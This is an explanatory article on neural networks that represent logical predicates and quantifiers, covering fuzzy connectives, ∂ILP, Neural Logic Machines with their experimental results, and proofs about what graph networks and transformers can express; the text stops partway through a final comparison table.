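# Neural networks with explicit predicates and quantifiers: how well they reason and how far their reasoning can be read

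## Predicates, quantifiers and what it means to read a network's reasoning

Some neural networks store statements such as "block a is on block b" as separate numbers, and combine those numbers with operations modelled on the logical terms "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". They belong to a field called neurosymbolic AI, which tries to join two older approaches to artificial intelligence. Symbolic programs reason with rules that a person can write down and check. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting a large number of weights, and usually nobody can say what rule a trained network follows. The two approaches are related, though. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) that the 1943 paper usually credited with founding neural networks treated these networks as a kind of logical system.

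Neural networks and programs that learn logical rules each fail where the other does well. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, describe programs that learn logical rules from a handful of examples and produce something a person can inspect and verify. Those programs break down if even some of the examples are mislabeled. Neural networks tolerate wrong labels and blurry inputs, but what they have learned is hard to inspect, and their accuracy tends to fall when a test problem is much bigger than the training problems. A network that kept its statements separate and combined them logically might have the strengths of both. We need some vocabulary from logic to ask whether any network does, and a toy world is enough to introduce it.

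### A world of three blocks

Three blocks, a, b and c, are stacked on a table. Block a sits on b, and b and c sit directly on the table. Each block has room for at most one other block directly on top of it.

The blocks are the *objects* (logicians also say constants). A *predicate* is a property of one object or a relation among several, and its *arity* is the number of objects it takes. Clear(x), meaning "nothing is on x", is *unary* (arity one), and On(x, y), meaning "x is directly on y", is *binary* (arity two). An *atom* is a predicate together with its arguments, such as On(x, y), where x and y can stand for any blocks. An atom is *ground* when every argument is a particular block, as in On(a, b), and a ground atom can be true or false.

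To put this into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. A unary predicate then needs one number per object, which is a vector. A binary predicate needs one number per ordered pair, which is a matrix:

| On(x, y) | y = a | y = b | y = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = a | – | 1 | 0 |
| x = b | 0 | – | 0 |
| x = c | 0 | 0 | – |

The diagonal is empty because no block sits on itself. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) omits the diagonal from every such table, since a unary predicate can express any relation between an object and itself. A predicate of arity three would fill a cube. These arrays are called truth table tensors, and they grow quickly with arity. For a hundred blocks, Clear needs a hundred numbers, On needs about ten thousand, and a three-place relation such as "x is between y and z" needs about a million.

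*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) computes the values of a predicate instead of storing such tables directly. It gives each object a list of numerical features and treats a predicate as a trainable function from those features to a number between 0 and 1. A formula with two open variables still produces an array with two axes, the same shape as a stored table.

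The *connectives* "and", "or" and "not" build larger statements out of atoms. On zeros and ones, "not p" is 1 − p, "p and q" is the smaller of the two numbers, and "p or q" is the larger. The *quantifiers* extend this to all the objects at once. "For all y" is one long "and", so it becomes a minimum over y; "there exists a y" is one long "or", so it becomes a maximum. A block is clear when, for all y, y is not on it:

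Clear(x) = minimum over y of (1 − On(y, x))

For block b, the other blocks are a and c. On(a, b) is 1 and On(c, b) is 0, so the candidates are 0 and 1, and Clear(b) = 0. For a and for c, every candidate is 1, so the vector for Clear, in the order a, b, c, is (1, 0, 1). This calculation reduced a matrix to a vector by working down its columns, and a further quantifier would reduce the vector to a single number. "Some block is clear" is the maximum of (1, 0, 1), which is 1, and "every block is clear" is the minimum, which is 0.

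### Rules that feed other rules

Knowing which blocks are clear, one can say which moves are legal:

CanMove(x, y) ← Clear(x) and Clear(y)

The arrow means "if". This rule is a *Horn clause* (strictly, a definite clause), in which the one atom on the left, the head, is true whenever all the atoms on the right, the body, are true. The definition of Clear does not fit this form because it contains a negation and a "for all". To evaluate CanMove, a network copies the Clear vector along both the rows and the columns of a new matrix and keeps the smaller of the two values in each cell. Only two cells are 1, so a can move onto c, and c onto a.

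So the table for On gave Clear, and Clear gave CanMove. Applying rules to known atoms, adding whatever follows, and then applying the rules again is *forward chaining*. It matters most when a rule mentions its own head. Evans and Grefenstette illustrate it with paths through a graph, and the same pair of rules defines what it is for one block to be somewhere above another:

Above(x, y) ← On(x, y)

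Above(x, y) ← On(x, z) and Above(z, y)

Suppose somebody now lifts a and b together and sets them on c, making a tower. The known atoms are On(a, b) and On(b, c). The first round of chaining adds Above(a, b) and Above(b, c). The second adds Above(a, c), using b for z. A third round adds nothing, so the process stops. With these rules, each extra block in the tower requires another round. A network that carries out about one round per layer therefore needs about one more layer for each extra block, and with a fixed number of layers it can't derive all the Above atoms for a tall enough tower.

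In the second rule, the variable z appears only in the body, where it means "there is some z". Numerically, the rule takes the smaller of On(x, z) and Above(z, y) for each z, then the largest of these values over all z. This is matrix multiplication with minimum in place of multiplication and maximum in place of addition, which is part of why this kind of logic fits so easily into neural network hardware and software.

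### When truth comes in degrees

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. A truth value that can only jump between 0 and 1 provides no such direction, so atoms in these networks can take any value from 0 to 1. The networks therefore need *fuzzy connectives*, versions of "and", "or" and "not" that accept such values.

In the first arrangement, with a on b and c on the table, a network might assign On(a, b) = 0.9, On(c, b) = 0.3, and 0.1 to each of the other four pairs. The minimum then gives Clear(b) = min(0.1, 0.7) = 0.1. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists many other ways to extend "for all" to fractions. One multiplies the values together, which gives 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Another, named after the logician Łukasiewicz, adds up how far each value falls short of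 1 and subtracts the total from 1, stopping at zero.

| | With exact values | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear(a) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Clear(b) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Clear(c) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |

When every atom is exactly 0 or 1, the three methods always agree. For values in between, they reflect different ideas of what a fraction means. The minimum makes a "for all" statement as true as its least true case, while the product gives the probability that several independent events all happen. Neither idea clearly fits the blocks. Since b has room for only one block, the probabilities that a is on b and that c is on b cannot add up to more than 1, but a network can still assign them 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. d'Avila Garcez and Odense distinguish a fuzzy reading, in which the world itself is vague and 0.3 is a degree of truth, from a probabilistic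 reading, in which the world is sharp and 0.3 is a chance. Networks in this family often use the formulas of one reading but are described in the vocabulary of the other.

The choice hardly matters with three blocks, because rounding to the nearest whole number gives the same answer in every column of the table, but it does matter with more. Suppose a block has nothing on it, but the network gives a value of 0.1 instead of 0 for each other block being on it. The minimum stays at 0.9 however many blocks there are. The product falls from 0.81 with two other blocks to 0.53 with six and 0.48 with seven, so with eight or more blocks in total, a network that multiplies will round a clear block down to "not clear". With the minimum, however, only the lowest input receives any training signal, which is one reason these networks are hard to train.

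### What a transformer holds instead

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has no table for On. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of transformers with weights set by hand, gives a definition that makes the comparison fairly easy. The network receives a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into one vector. In practice, this vector is often thousands of numbers long. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, and each layer has two parts.

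The first part is attention, which moves information between tokens. For each pair of tokens i and j, the layer computes a query vector from token i and a key vector from token j, and multiplies them together (with a scaling factor) to get a score. It turns the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to combine information from the other tokens. The second part is the *feed-forward layer*, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector, so the vectors act as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of models.

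Attention scores resemble the truth table of a binary predicate, with one number for each pair of tokens. However, the weights for a token must sum to 1, so a token that stands in the same relation to four others can give each of them only 0.25, where a truth table would have four ones. Each layer also computes its scores afresh from the current vectors, uses them to set how much to copy from each token, and does not pass them on. To carry the fact that a is on b from one layer to the next, a transformer therefore has to store it in the vector for one of the tokens.

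Finding where a model represents a concept is not straightforward. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of possible vectors, or for more complicated shapes, that track a concept. Even a direction that tracks the concept may be only one of several places where the model represents it.

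Transformers can still do logic. Yang and colleagues show that a feed-forward layer can exactly compute any Boolean function (any combination of "and", "or" and "not" on a fixed number of true-or-false inputs) and the minimum or maximum of two numbers. Someone could build a transformer by hand in which the fifth number in the vector for block a is Clear(a). Ordinary training does not require that layout, whereas a network with truth tables has something like it from the start.

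### Four questions inside the word "readable"

It is tempting to conclude that a network with truth tables is readable and a transformer is not. But the word runs together at least four questions:

1. Does a given number in the network stand for an atom that a person can name?
2. Can a person state the rule that takes the network from some atoms to others?
3. Does the stated rule agree with the network on every input?
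4. Can anyone prove that the network has a certain property, such as never making a certain mistake?

The research on these networks answers them differently, sometimes for one and the same network.

In the blocks world, somebody decided in advance that row a, column b would mean "a is on b". In a trained network, people choose meanings in advance only for the inputs and outputs, and training fills in the tables between them. A table with one number per pair has the form of a binary predicate, but it might mean "above", "above or to the left of", or nothing that has a name. Barez and colleagues set a sensible standard for claiming that a number represents a concept. The number should predict whether the concept is present, and changing it should change the network's behaviour to match. Without some standard, the naming is worthless, because the same unit can be read in different ways. For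 example, a unit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true, but "or" if 1 means false. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out, anyone free to choose the mapping from numbers to meanings can make any network encode any body of knowledge.

A reader can know what a network's atoms mean without knowing the rule that connects them. Dong and colleagues gave their networks truth tables and quantifiers, but they say the learned rules remain implicit in the weights, and they leave extracting them to future work. Evans and Grefenstette, whose system does print its rules, concede that large learned programs full of invented predicates become less readable, though they think a complicated program is still better than a large array of decimals.

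A printed rule may also fail to match the network it came from. Suppose someone inspects the network that multiplies and prints the rule "x is clear if no block is on it". Given the slightly wrong values of 0.1 above, the rule and the network agree in every world of up to seven blocks. With eight, they disagree, because the rule implies that the block is clear and the network classifies it as not clear. In logical terms, the rule is not *sound* for this network. Tests on smaller worlds would never reveal this. Reported "fidelity" or "completeness" may not reveal it either, because according to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), these terms often refer in this literature to agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

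Although the rule misdescribes the network, one can still prove that the network never calls a covered block clear, provided it assigns at least 0.9 to the atom for the block on top. One factor in the product is then at most 0.1 and the rest are at most 1, so Clear is at most 0.1 in a world of any size. The minimum has the same guarantee, but a plain average does not. Van Krieken and colleagues also consider the average as a version of "for all" because it gives every input a training signal, but with one block on top at 0.9 and nine others at 0, it puts Clear at 0.91.

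That proof took three lines because the network was a single formula with known inputs. Proofs are much harder to get for trained networks. Barez and colleagues warn that explanations of a model's internal mechanisms are often incomplete and do not by themselves guarantee safety. Dong and colleagues could not prove their networks accurate by inspecting the learned rules, so they tested the networks on many random problems. Such a test can show that failures are rare among the kinds of problems sampled, but the network might still fail on a particular arrangement of blocks.

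## Experiments on small symbolic worlds: Neural Logic Machines

A person can write the rules for Clear, CanMove and Above in a few minutes, but it is much harder to get a network to find such rules from examples and have them still work in worlds far larger than those it trained on. The Neural Logic Machine, which Dong and colleagues published in 2019, generalized to such larger worlds on a range of toy problems. It is easiest to understand by comparison with an earlier system that picks its rules from a list.

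### Picking rules from a list

Evans and Grefenstette called their 2017 system differentiable inductive logic programming, or ∂ILP. Their simplest worked example amounts to learning Above from On. For a tower of four blocks, the system receives the facts On(a, b), On(b, c) and On(c, d), along with the correct value of Above for every pair of blocks.

A person first supplies a template, which limits the kinds of rule the system may consider. Here the template allows two rules. The first may use only On and no extra variables. The second must use Above and may use one extra variable, z. A program then writes out every rule that fits the template and has two atoms in its body, and removes duplicates and circular rules. This leaves 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second. They include the correct definition of Above, along with many useless candidates such as "x is above y if x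 is on itself and y is above x".

The system gives a weight to each pair of a first and a second rule, 8 × 58 = 464 weights in all, and rescales the weights to be positive and sum to 1. In each round of forward chaining, it applies all 464 pairs to the current truth values and takes the weighted average of the results. After three rounds, it compares its values for Above with the right answers, and gradient descent shifts weight towards the pairs that reduce the error. If training goes well, nearly all the weight ends up on one pair, and the system prints those two rules.

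The main appeal of ∂ILP is that people can read the rules it prints. In one experiment, Evans and Grefenstette gave it the numbers from 0 to 6, a predicate for "the next number", and labels showing which numbers are divisible by three. The system invented predicates for "two more than" and "three more than", then printed a program in which 0 is divisible by three, and so is any number three more than a number divisible by three. Evans and Grefenstette tested the program only on 7, 8 and 9, but anyone who reads it can see that it is right for every number.

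However, only 10% of 200 runs, each from different random starting weights, found a working program for that task. Every run succeeded on 11 of the 20 tasks in the paper, and the success rates on the other tasks fell in between. Evans and Grefenstette do not consider this a serious problem, because the error on the training examples shows which runs have failed. The choice of fuzzy "and" also mattered a lot. With the product, every run learned to tell even numbers from odd ones, but with the minimum only 44% did. The minimum did better on just one of the 20 tasks. Wrong labels did less damage. With one training label in ten wrong, the error stayed at or near zero on five of the six tasks they tried.

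The main weakness of ∂ILP is that it scales poorly, because during training it has to work out what every combination of candidate rules implies for every ground atom. By the paper's formula, the intermediate results for the tower example take up about 184,000 numbers with four blocks and about 2.8 billion with a hundred. Evans and Grefenstette therefore limited predicates to at most two arguments. They also name the need for a template as the key weakness of systems like theirs. They tried searching through templates automatically, but this took a massive amount of computation.

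### What one layer does

In the Neural Logic Machine, Dong and colleagues replaced the list of candidate rules with small neural networks. A few fixed operations give each network the truth values it needs.

Each layer keeps one group of truth tables for each arity, from 0 up to a maximum B, which Dong and colleagues call the breadth. The group for arity 0 holds single numbers about the whole world, such as the truth of "some block is clear". To compute a layer's tables of arity r, the machine takes four steps:

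1. *Expansion.* It takes the previous layer's tables of arity r − 1 and copies each one along a new axis. Moveable(x), for example, becomes a matrix in which row x has the same value in every column.
2. *Reduction.* It takes the previous layer's tables of arity r + 1 and removes the last argument of each in two ways, by a maximum ("there exists") and by a minimum ("for all").
3. *Permutation.* It puts the results together with the previous layer's own tables of arity r, and adds a copy of every table for each possible order of the arguments. On(x, y) then sits next to On(y, x).
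4. *Shared network.* For each tuple of r objects, a small network reads all the numbers that now line up for that tuple and outputs the values of the new predicates. It uses the same weights for every tuple.

In the experiments, these small networks have no hidden layer. Each new predicate is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This is enough to compute "p and q". The sum 20p + 20q − 30 is 10 when both inputs are 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.99995, and −10 or lower otherwise, which it turns into almost 0. Computing "exactly one of p and q" takes two layers.

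### A legal move in three layers

Dong and colleagues illustrate their design with two rules for the blocks world. An object is moveable if it is clear and is not the ground, and moving x onto y is valid if x is moveable and y is placeable. An object is placeable if it is clear or is the ground. We can trace these rules in the world where a sits on b by adding the ground as a fourth object, so that b and c are on the ground.

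In layer 1, the network for pairs receives both On(x, y) and On(y, x), so it can output 1 − On(y, x), which means "y is not on x". It needs this step because reduction removes only the last argument. Reducing On(x, y) directly would give whether x is on something, but we need to know whether something is on x.

In layer 2, the minimum of that new table over y gives Clear(x). The network for single objects combines Clear with IsGround, which layer 1 has passed along. A weighted sum of 20 Clear(x) − 20 IsGround(x) − 10 gives Moveable, and changing the first minus sign to a plus gives Placeable:

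| | a | b | c | ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsGround(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear(x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moveable(x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Placeable(x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In layer 3, expansion turns Moveable and Placeable into matrices, and permutation supplies Placeable(y) next to Moveable(x). An "and" then gives ValidMove(x, y), which is 1 in four cells. Block a can go onto c or the ground, and c can go onto a or the ground. (The last of these changes nothing, since c is already there, but the rule allows it.)

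Other weights would also work, and a trained machine might produce the same four cells through tables that have no name in English.

### Why the weights stay the same while the cost grows

The same small network handles every tuple, so the number of weights does not depend on the number of objects, and a machine trained on small worlds can run on large ones without any change. For example, in a machine that keeps eight predicates of each arity, the network for pairs receives 8 numbers per pair from the tables of arity 1, 8 from those of arity 2, and 16 from those of arity 3, since each of these gives both a minimum and a maximum. Permutation doubles these 32 numbers to 64. Turning 64 numbers into 8 takes 512 weights and 8 constants. The machine uses the same 520 parameters for the 90 ordered pairs of 10 objects as for the 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 objects.

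The running time grows with the number of objects. Dong and colleagues give it as O(m^B D C²), where m is the number of objects, B is the breadth, D is the depth in layers, and C is the maximum number of predicates per group. The largest group has about m^B tuples, and for each tuple, each layer computes C outputs from a number of inputs proportional to C. The notation omits constant factors, including the number of ways to order B arguments, which is 2 for pairs but 24 for four objects.

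In this formula, breadth adds the most computation. A family tree of 20 people has 6,840 ordered triples, and one of 100 people has 970,200. Dong and colleagues suggest keeping the number of objects below about 1,000. Extra predicates add less computation, since doubling C only roughly quadruples it, whereas the computation for ∂ILP grows exponentially with the number of predicates it needs.

### From 20 relatives to 100

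For the family-tree tasks, Dong and colleagues trained on trees of 20 people and tested on trees of 20 and 100. The inputs were four relations (son, daughter, father and mother), and the task was to infer another property or relation for everyone in the tree. For the graph tasks, they trained on graphs of 10 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 50. The main neural baseline was a memory network, which stores facts in a list of slots and queries the list several times before answering.

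The table below gives the memory network's accuracy averaged over true and false cases, so a network that always answered "no" would get 50%. The last column gives the share of ten training runs in which the Neural Logic Machine reached a very low training error.

| Task | Memory network, training size | Memory network, larger size | Neural Logic Machine, larger size | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
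| Has a father | 99.9% | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a sister | 85.5% | 66.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Grandparent | 84.7% | 63.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncle | 85.8% | 64.0% | 100% | 90% |
| Maternal great uncle | 98.4% | 81.7% | 100% | 20% |
| Next to a red node | 94.6% | 91.9% | 100% | 90% |
| Path of at most 4 edges | 90.5% | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 58.8% | 67.9% | 100% | 60% |
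| Exactly 1 neighbour | 99.7% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Exactly 2 neighbours | 61.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% |

The memory network got worse on larger worlds in eight of the ten tasks. But ∂ILP, a predecessor of the Neural Logic Machine that outputs readable rules, also scored 100% on nine of the ten. It failed only on "exactly 2 neighbours", where it ran out of memory because the task needs a predicate with three arguments. The Neural Logic Machine therefore had little advantage over ∂ILP on problems this simple.

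Neural Logic Machines showed their advantage over ∂ILP in three tasks that require a series of actions, which ∂ILP could not scale to. The machines learned these tasks by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.01 for each move. They trained on problems with at most 12 objects (blocks, numbers or nodes).

| Task | Memory network, 10 objects | Memory network, 50 objects | Neural Logic Machine, 10 objects | Neural Logic Machine, 50 objects | Successful runs |
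|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 0% | 0% | 100% (12 moves) | 100% (84 moves) | 40% |
| Sorting | 100% (22 moves) | 90% (987 moves) | 100% (8 moves) | 100% (45 moves) | 100% |
| Finding a path | 45% (13 moves) | 12% (43 moves) | 100% (4 moves) | 100% (4 moves) | 60% |

In the blocks world, the machine had to rearrange one set of blocks to match another. Its solutions for 50 blocks were fairly efficient, averaging 84 moves, while putting every block on the ground and then building the target takes up to about 100. In sorting, the machine's 45 swaps were about the fewest possible, since a random order of 50 numbers needs 45.5 on average.

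Dong and colleagues did not include a transformer among their baselines, although the architecture had been available since 2017. The memory network was also a somewhat weak baseline, because it had to recognize each object by an arbitrary identification number, whereas a Neural Logic Machine treats all objects alike by design. Some of the performance gap may come from this symmetry, which other architectures can also have, rather than from anything specifically logical.

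### Failed runs and a curriculum

The 100% scores must describe the successful runs, and for some tasks most runs failed. Only two in ten succeeded for maternal great uncles and four in ten for the blocks world. Dong and colleagues attribute the low rate for maternal great uncles to a shortage of examples, because few pairs in a random tree of 20 people have that relationship. When they allowed training trees of up to 30 people, half the runs succeeded. As with ∂ILP, researchers can identify failed runs during training and discard them without looking at the test problems. But the scores then show what the design can learn, and give little indication of what it will learn in any one run.

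The three action tasks also needed a curriculum. In the blocks world, the first lesson had 2 blocks and the eleventh had 12. After each stretch of training, Dong and colleagues tested the machine on problems from recent lessons and moved it to the next lesson only if it passed. The pass mark rose by half a percentage point per lesson, to 100% for the last one. They kept the solved and unsolved test problems in separate pools and drew on both for further training, to keep the machine from getting stuck with a mediocre strategy.

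The machine needed still more help in the blocks world. It trained on a side task of predicting which moves were valid, and Dong and colleagues matched each block by hand with its counterpart in the target world before the final choice of move. The machine does start without any rules from a person, as they stress, but it got some knowledge of the problem in other ways.

### More objects, but no more steps

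Perfect scores at five times the training size are good evidence that the machine did not memorize particular trees or graphs. They are also consistent with its use of minimums and maximums, which, unlike products, don't drift as objects are added. However, a single wrong value can change a maximum, and such an error is more likely in a larger world.

But the larger worlds did not require longer chains of reasoning. A grandparent is two steps away in a family of any size. The limit of 6 edges on a path is the same in a graph of 50 nodes as in one of 10. In the path-finding task, the distance to the target went up to 5 in training and was only 4 in testing. Solving the larger blocks worlds took more moves, but choosing each move did not take more deduction, because the inputs already included the relation "higher than" for every pair of objects.

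A fixed number of layers cannot compute Above for towers of every height, because taller towers need more rounds of chaining. Each layer of a Neural Logic Machine has its own weights, and Dong and colleagues exclude rules that refer to themselves. ∂ILP can learn such rules because it applies the same rules in every round. *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a Neural Logic Machine whose layers all share the same weights, so it can run more layers on a larger graph.

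A score of 100% on random tests does not rule out rare failures. Dong and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 random problems. A machine that solves 1,000 random blocks worlds without a failure probably fails on fewer than about 0.3% of them (with 95% confidence). They also ran one blocks-world machine on 100,000 problems without a failure, and calculated with 99.7% confidence that its accuracy was at least 99.98%. The divisibility program that ∂ILP printed needs no such calculation, because a reader can check that it is correct for all numbers. Nobody can check a Neural Logic Machine this way, because its rules stay implicit in its weights.

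### Later tests

Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, reran the action tasks while developing a related design whose rules can be printed. Using the original code, they again got 100% from the best runs of the Neural Logic Machine on sorting, path finding and the blocks world, with both 10 and 50 objects. They copied the earlier scores for the family trees and graphs, so their paper does not replicate those. They also measured memory use and found that the Neural Logic Machine soon ran out of memory on "exactly 2 neighbours" as the graphs grew. Dong and colleagues had used a breadth of 4 for that task, so each of the largest tables has more than 5.5 million entries for a graph of 50 nodes.

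A different group, Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), used these machines for planning. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* tested them in eight domains from an international planning competition. After training on blocks worlds with 2 to 6 objects, a machine improved a planner's performance on problems with up to 50. The machine only estimates how far a situation is from the goal, by learning a correction to a standard formula. A search program that knows the legal moves builds the plan, so a bad estimate can waste time or lead to a longer plan but can't add an illegal move. This seems a sensible way to use a network whose rules nobody can read. *NeSIG* (2023) uses Neural Logic Machines to generate new planning problems, on the grounds that they can express more than graph neural networks.

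According to *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (Xiao, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2023), networks of this kind could barely handle graphs with more than 100 nodes in practice. A graph with 10,000 nodes has about a trillion triples. But most of the entries are zero. In a family graph, for example, most pairs of people are not grandparent and grandchild. The paper's version stores only the nonzero entries. It penalizes the network during training for using too many of them, drops the unimportant ones when it runs, and trains on small pieces of the graph. These changes made it possible to work with real databases of more than 10,000 nodes. The resulting logic is less complete, because the reduction step keeps the maximum and drops the minimum, so "for all" is no longer built in.

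### Where the atoms come from

In nearly all of these experiments, the input was already a set of logical atoms. The blocks-world machine received twelve ready-made relations for each pair of objects, such as "to the left of" and "has the same identity as", rather than a picture of the blocks. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such symbolic input may not be easy to get elsewhere, for example in health care, where many measurements are real numbers.

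They made one small attempt at more realistic input, replacing the colours in the task "next to a red node" with images of handwritten digits. They trained an image network and a Neural Logic Machine together to recognize nodes next to a 0. After training on graphs of 10 nodes, the two networks together reached 99.4% on graphs of 50.

A high score like this does not guarantee that the atoms mean what one would expect. Evans and Grefenstette let ∂ILP learn its own mapping from digit images to numbers. In a task about which number comes just before another, it sometimes learned to read a 0 as 9, a 1 as 8, and so on. Reversing the numbers turns "comes just before" into "comes just after", which the system already had as an input, so it answered correctly with a simple rule even though it mislabeled nearly every digit.

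A more recent system suggests that perception is still a bottleneck for this broader family. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies one shared operation to every pair of objects, as Neural Logic Machines do. It represents each object in an image as a string of bits and compares two objects bit by bit, so its output depends on how they differ, not on what they are. The model is much smaller than the transformers it was compared with, and it did better when the training data contained few different objects. On unfamiliar shapes, however, it lost as much accuracy as the transformers, from a lower starting point, even though the rules it had learned carried over to those shapes.

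## What mathematics says these networks and transformers can express

Experiments show what particular training runs found. A proof can settle whether any choice of weights would solve a problem at all. The rule for grandparents is enough to show how such proofs work:

Grandparent(x, y) ← Parent(x, z) and Parent(z, y)

The grandparent rule needs three variables. Two are enough to say "x has a grandchild", because a formula can reuse a variable: "there is a y such that Parent(x, y), and there is an x such that Parent(y, x)". The second "there is an x" gives x a new meaning, which is harmless because the rest of the formula doesn't refer to the original x. The grandparent rule, however, relates x to y, so both must keep their meanings while a third variable stands for the person between them.

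Two small families are enough to prove that no two-variable formula can define "grandparent". Ann is the parent of Bob, who is the parent of Cara. Dan is the parent of Eve, who is the parent of Finn. Neither the pair (Ann, Cara) nor the pair (Ann, Finn) is a parent and child. In a two-variable formula, any part that starts with a quantifier uses up one variable, so it can describe only one member of the pair. No such description separates Cara from Finn, because swapping the two families preserves who is whose parent. Every two-variable formula therefore gives both pairs the same answer, although Ann is Cara's grandparent and not Finn's.

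The same argument applies to a network that stores one vector per person and treats all people alike. It gives Cara and Finn identical vectors, so it can't relate Ann to only one of them. One solution is to mark Ann with a special input and let the mark spread two steps down the tree, where it reaches Cara but not Finn. This works only for Ann, so covering everyone takes one run per person. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (2025) proves that a network that marks d objects in turn can distinguish no more than a logic with d + 2 variables can.

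The other solution is to give people distinct names and store the names in the vectors. The network first stores Bob's name in Cara's vector as her parent, then copies Ann's name there from Bob's vector. This takes little space for parents, since nobody has more than two. In a graph where a node can have thousands of neighbours, a vector might need room for thousands of names.

### Networks with one vector per object

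Graph neural networks are the standard networks of this kind. Each layer computes a node's new vector from its old vector and the collection of its neighbours' vectors. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) identifies which logical properties of a node such a network can compute correctly on every graph.

The starting point is the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure from 1968 for telling graphs apart. Every node starts with a colour. In each round, it gets a new colour that encodes its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have each colour, they are different graphs. The test can miss differences, though. For example, it can't tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all the nodes start with the same colour, because every node has two neighbours and so their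 colours always match. A graph neural network can't separate nodes that the test colours alike. A theorem from 1992 shows that two-variable logic with counting, which adds quantifiers such as "there are at least three", separates exactly the same nodes as the test.

Graph neural networks can't compute every formula of that logic. For example, "x is red, and some node is blue" needs only two variables, but the networks can't compute it because information moves one edge per layer, so a blue node that is far away, or in an unconnected part of the graph, has no effect on x. Barceló and colleagues proved that the first-order formulas (those whose quantifiers range over objects, like all the formulas so far) that these networks can compute are exactly those of *graded modal logic*, in which every quantifier ranges over the neighbours of the current node. This limit holds however the network combines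 its vectors.

Adding a step called a readout removes this limit. In a readout, each layer also adds up the vectors of all the nodes and passes the total to every node. The network can then compute every formula of two-variable counting logic. Barceló and colleagues left open whether it can compute any first-order formulas outside that logic. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) proves that it can.

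What a network can express also depends on how it pools its inputs. A network with readouts that takes a maximum instead of a sum can still compute every two-variable formula without counting quantifiers, according to *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025). A network that sums can also compute some properties outside first-order logic. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example "x has more red neighbours than blue ones" (the paper uses other labels), which no first-order formula expresses for graphs of every size.

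### When binary atoms add power

*On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks*, by Luo, Mao and colleagues, proves that a Neural Logic Machine of breadth 2 can distinguish exactly the same graphs as a network with one vector per object, even though the machine has a number for every pair of objects. This is because each layer updates the pair (x, y) using only the old values for (x, y) and (y, x) and facts about x alone and y alone, so it never combines Parent(x, z) with Parent(z, y). A machine of breadth 3 can combine them in a table with axes x, y and z, and then take the maximum over z.

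In general, a machine of breadth B that pools by summing can compute every counting formula with B variables. Some of those formulas cannot be computed with breadth B − 1, whatever the depth. The claim that binary atoms add power fails for breadth 2, but from breadth 3 upwards extra depth cannot make up for a smaller breadth. Luo and colleagues prove this hierarchy for numbers with a fixed number of bits and for numbers of unlimited precision.

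The Edge Transformer gets the third variable without storing triples. It stores one vector per pair of nodes and updates the vector for (x, y) by combining those for (x, z) and (z, y) for every node z. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (Müller, Kusuma and colleagues, 2024) proves that it distinguishes exactly the same graphs as a stronger Weisfeiler-Leman test that colours pairs of nodes, and therefore the same graphs as three-variable counting logic. Papers name this test differently. Müller and colleagues call it 2-FWL and describe its power as that of a different test, 3-WL, while under the convention in *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (2026) it is 2-WL. The theorem applies to one graph size at a time, so it does not guarantee that a single set of weights works for all sizes.

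Three variables also go further than they seem to. "Great-grandmother" appears to need four people and so four variables. But Müller and colleagues write it as

GreatGrandmother(x, a) = there is a y such that [there is an a such that Mother(x, a) and Mother(a, y)] and Mother(y, a)

Here Mother(x, a) means that a is the mother of x. The variable a stands for the mother of x inside the brackets and for the great-grandmother outside them. The bracketed part is Grandmother(x, y), which the network can compute in one layer and reuse in the next.

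An ordinary transformer can match this too, if its input has a token for every triple of nodes. *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) has a general construction for tokens that stand for tuples of nodes, given suitable information about which nodes each tuple contains. The drawback is the cost, since attention then compares every triple with every other triple:

| Network | What it stores | Variables in the matching counting logic | Combinations per layer with 50 objects |
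|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network with readout | Single objects | 2 | At most about 2,500 |
| Neural Logic Machine, breadth 2 | Up to pairs | 2 | About 2,500 |
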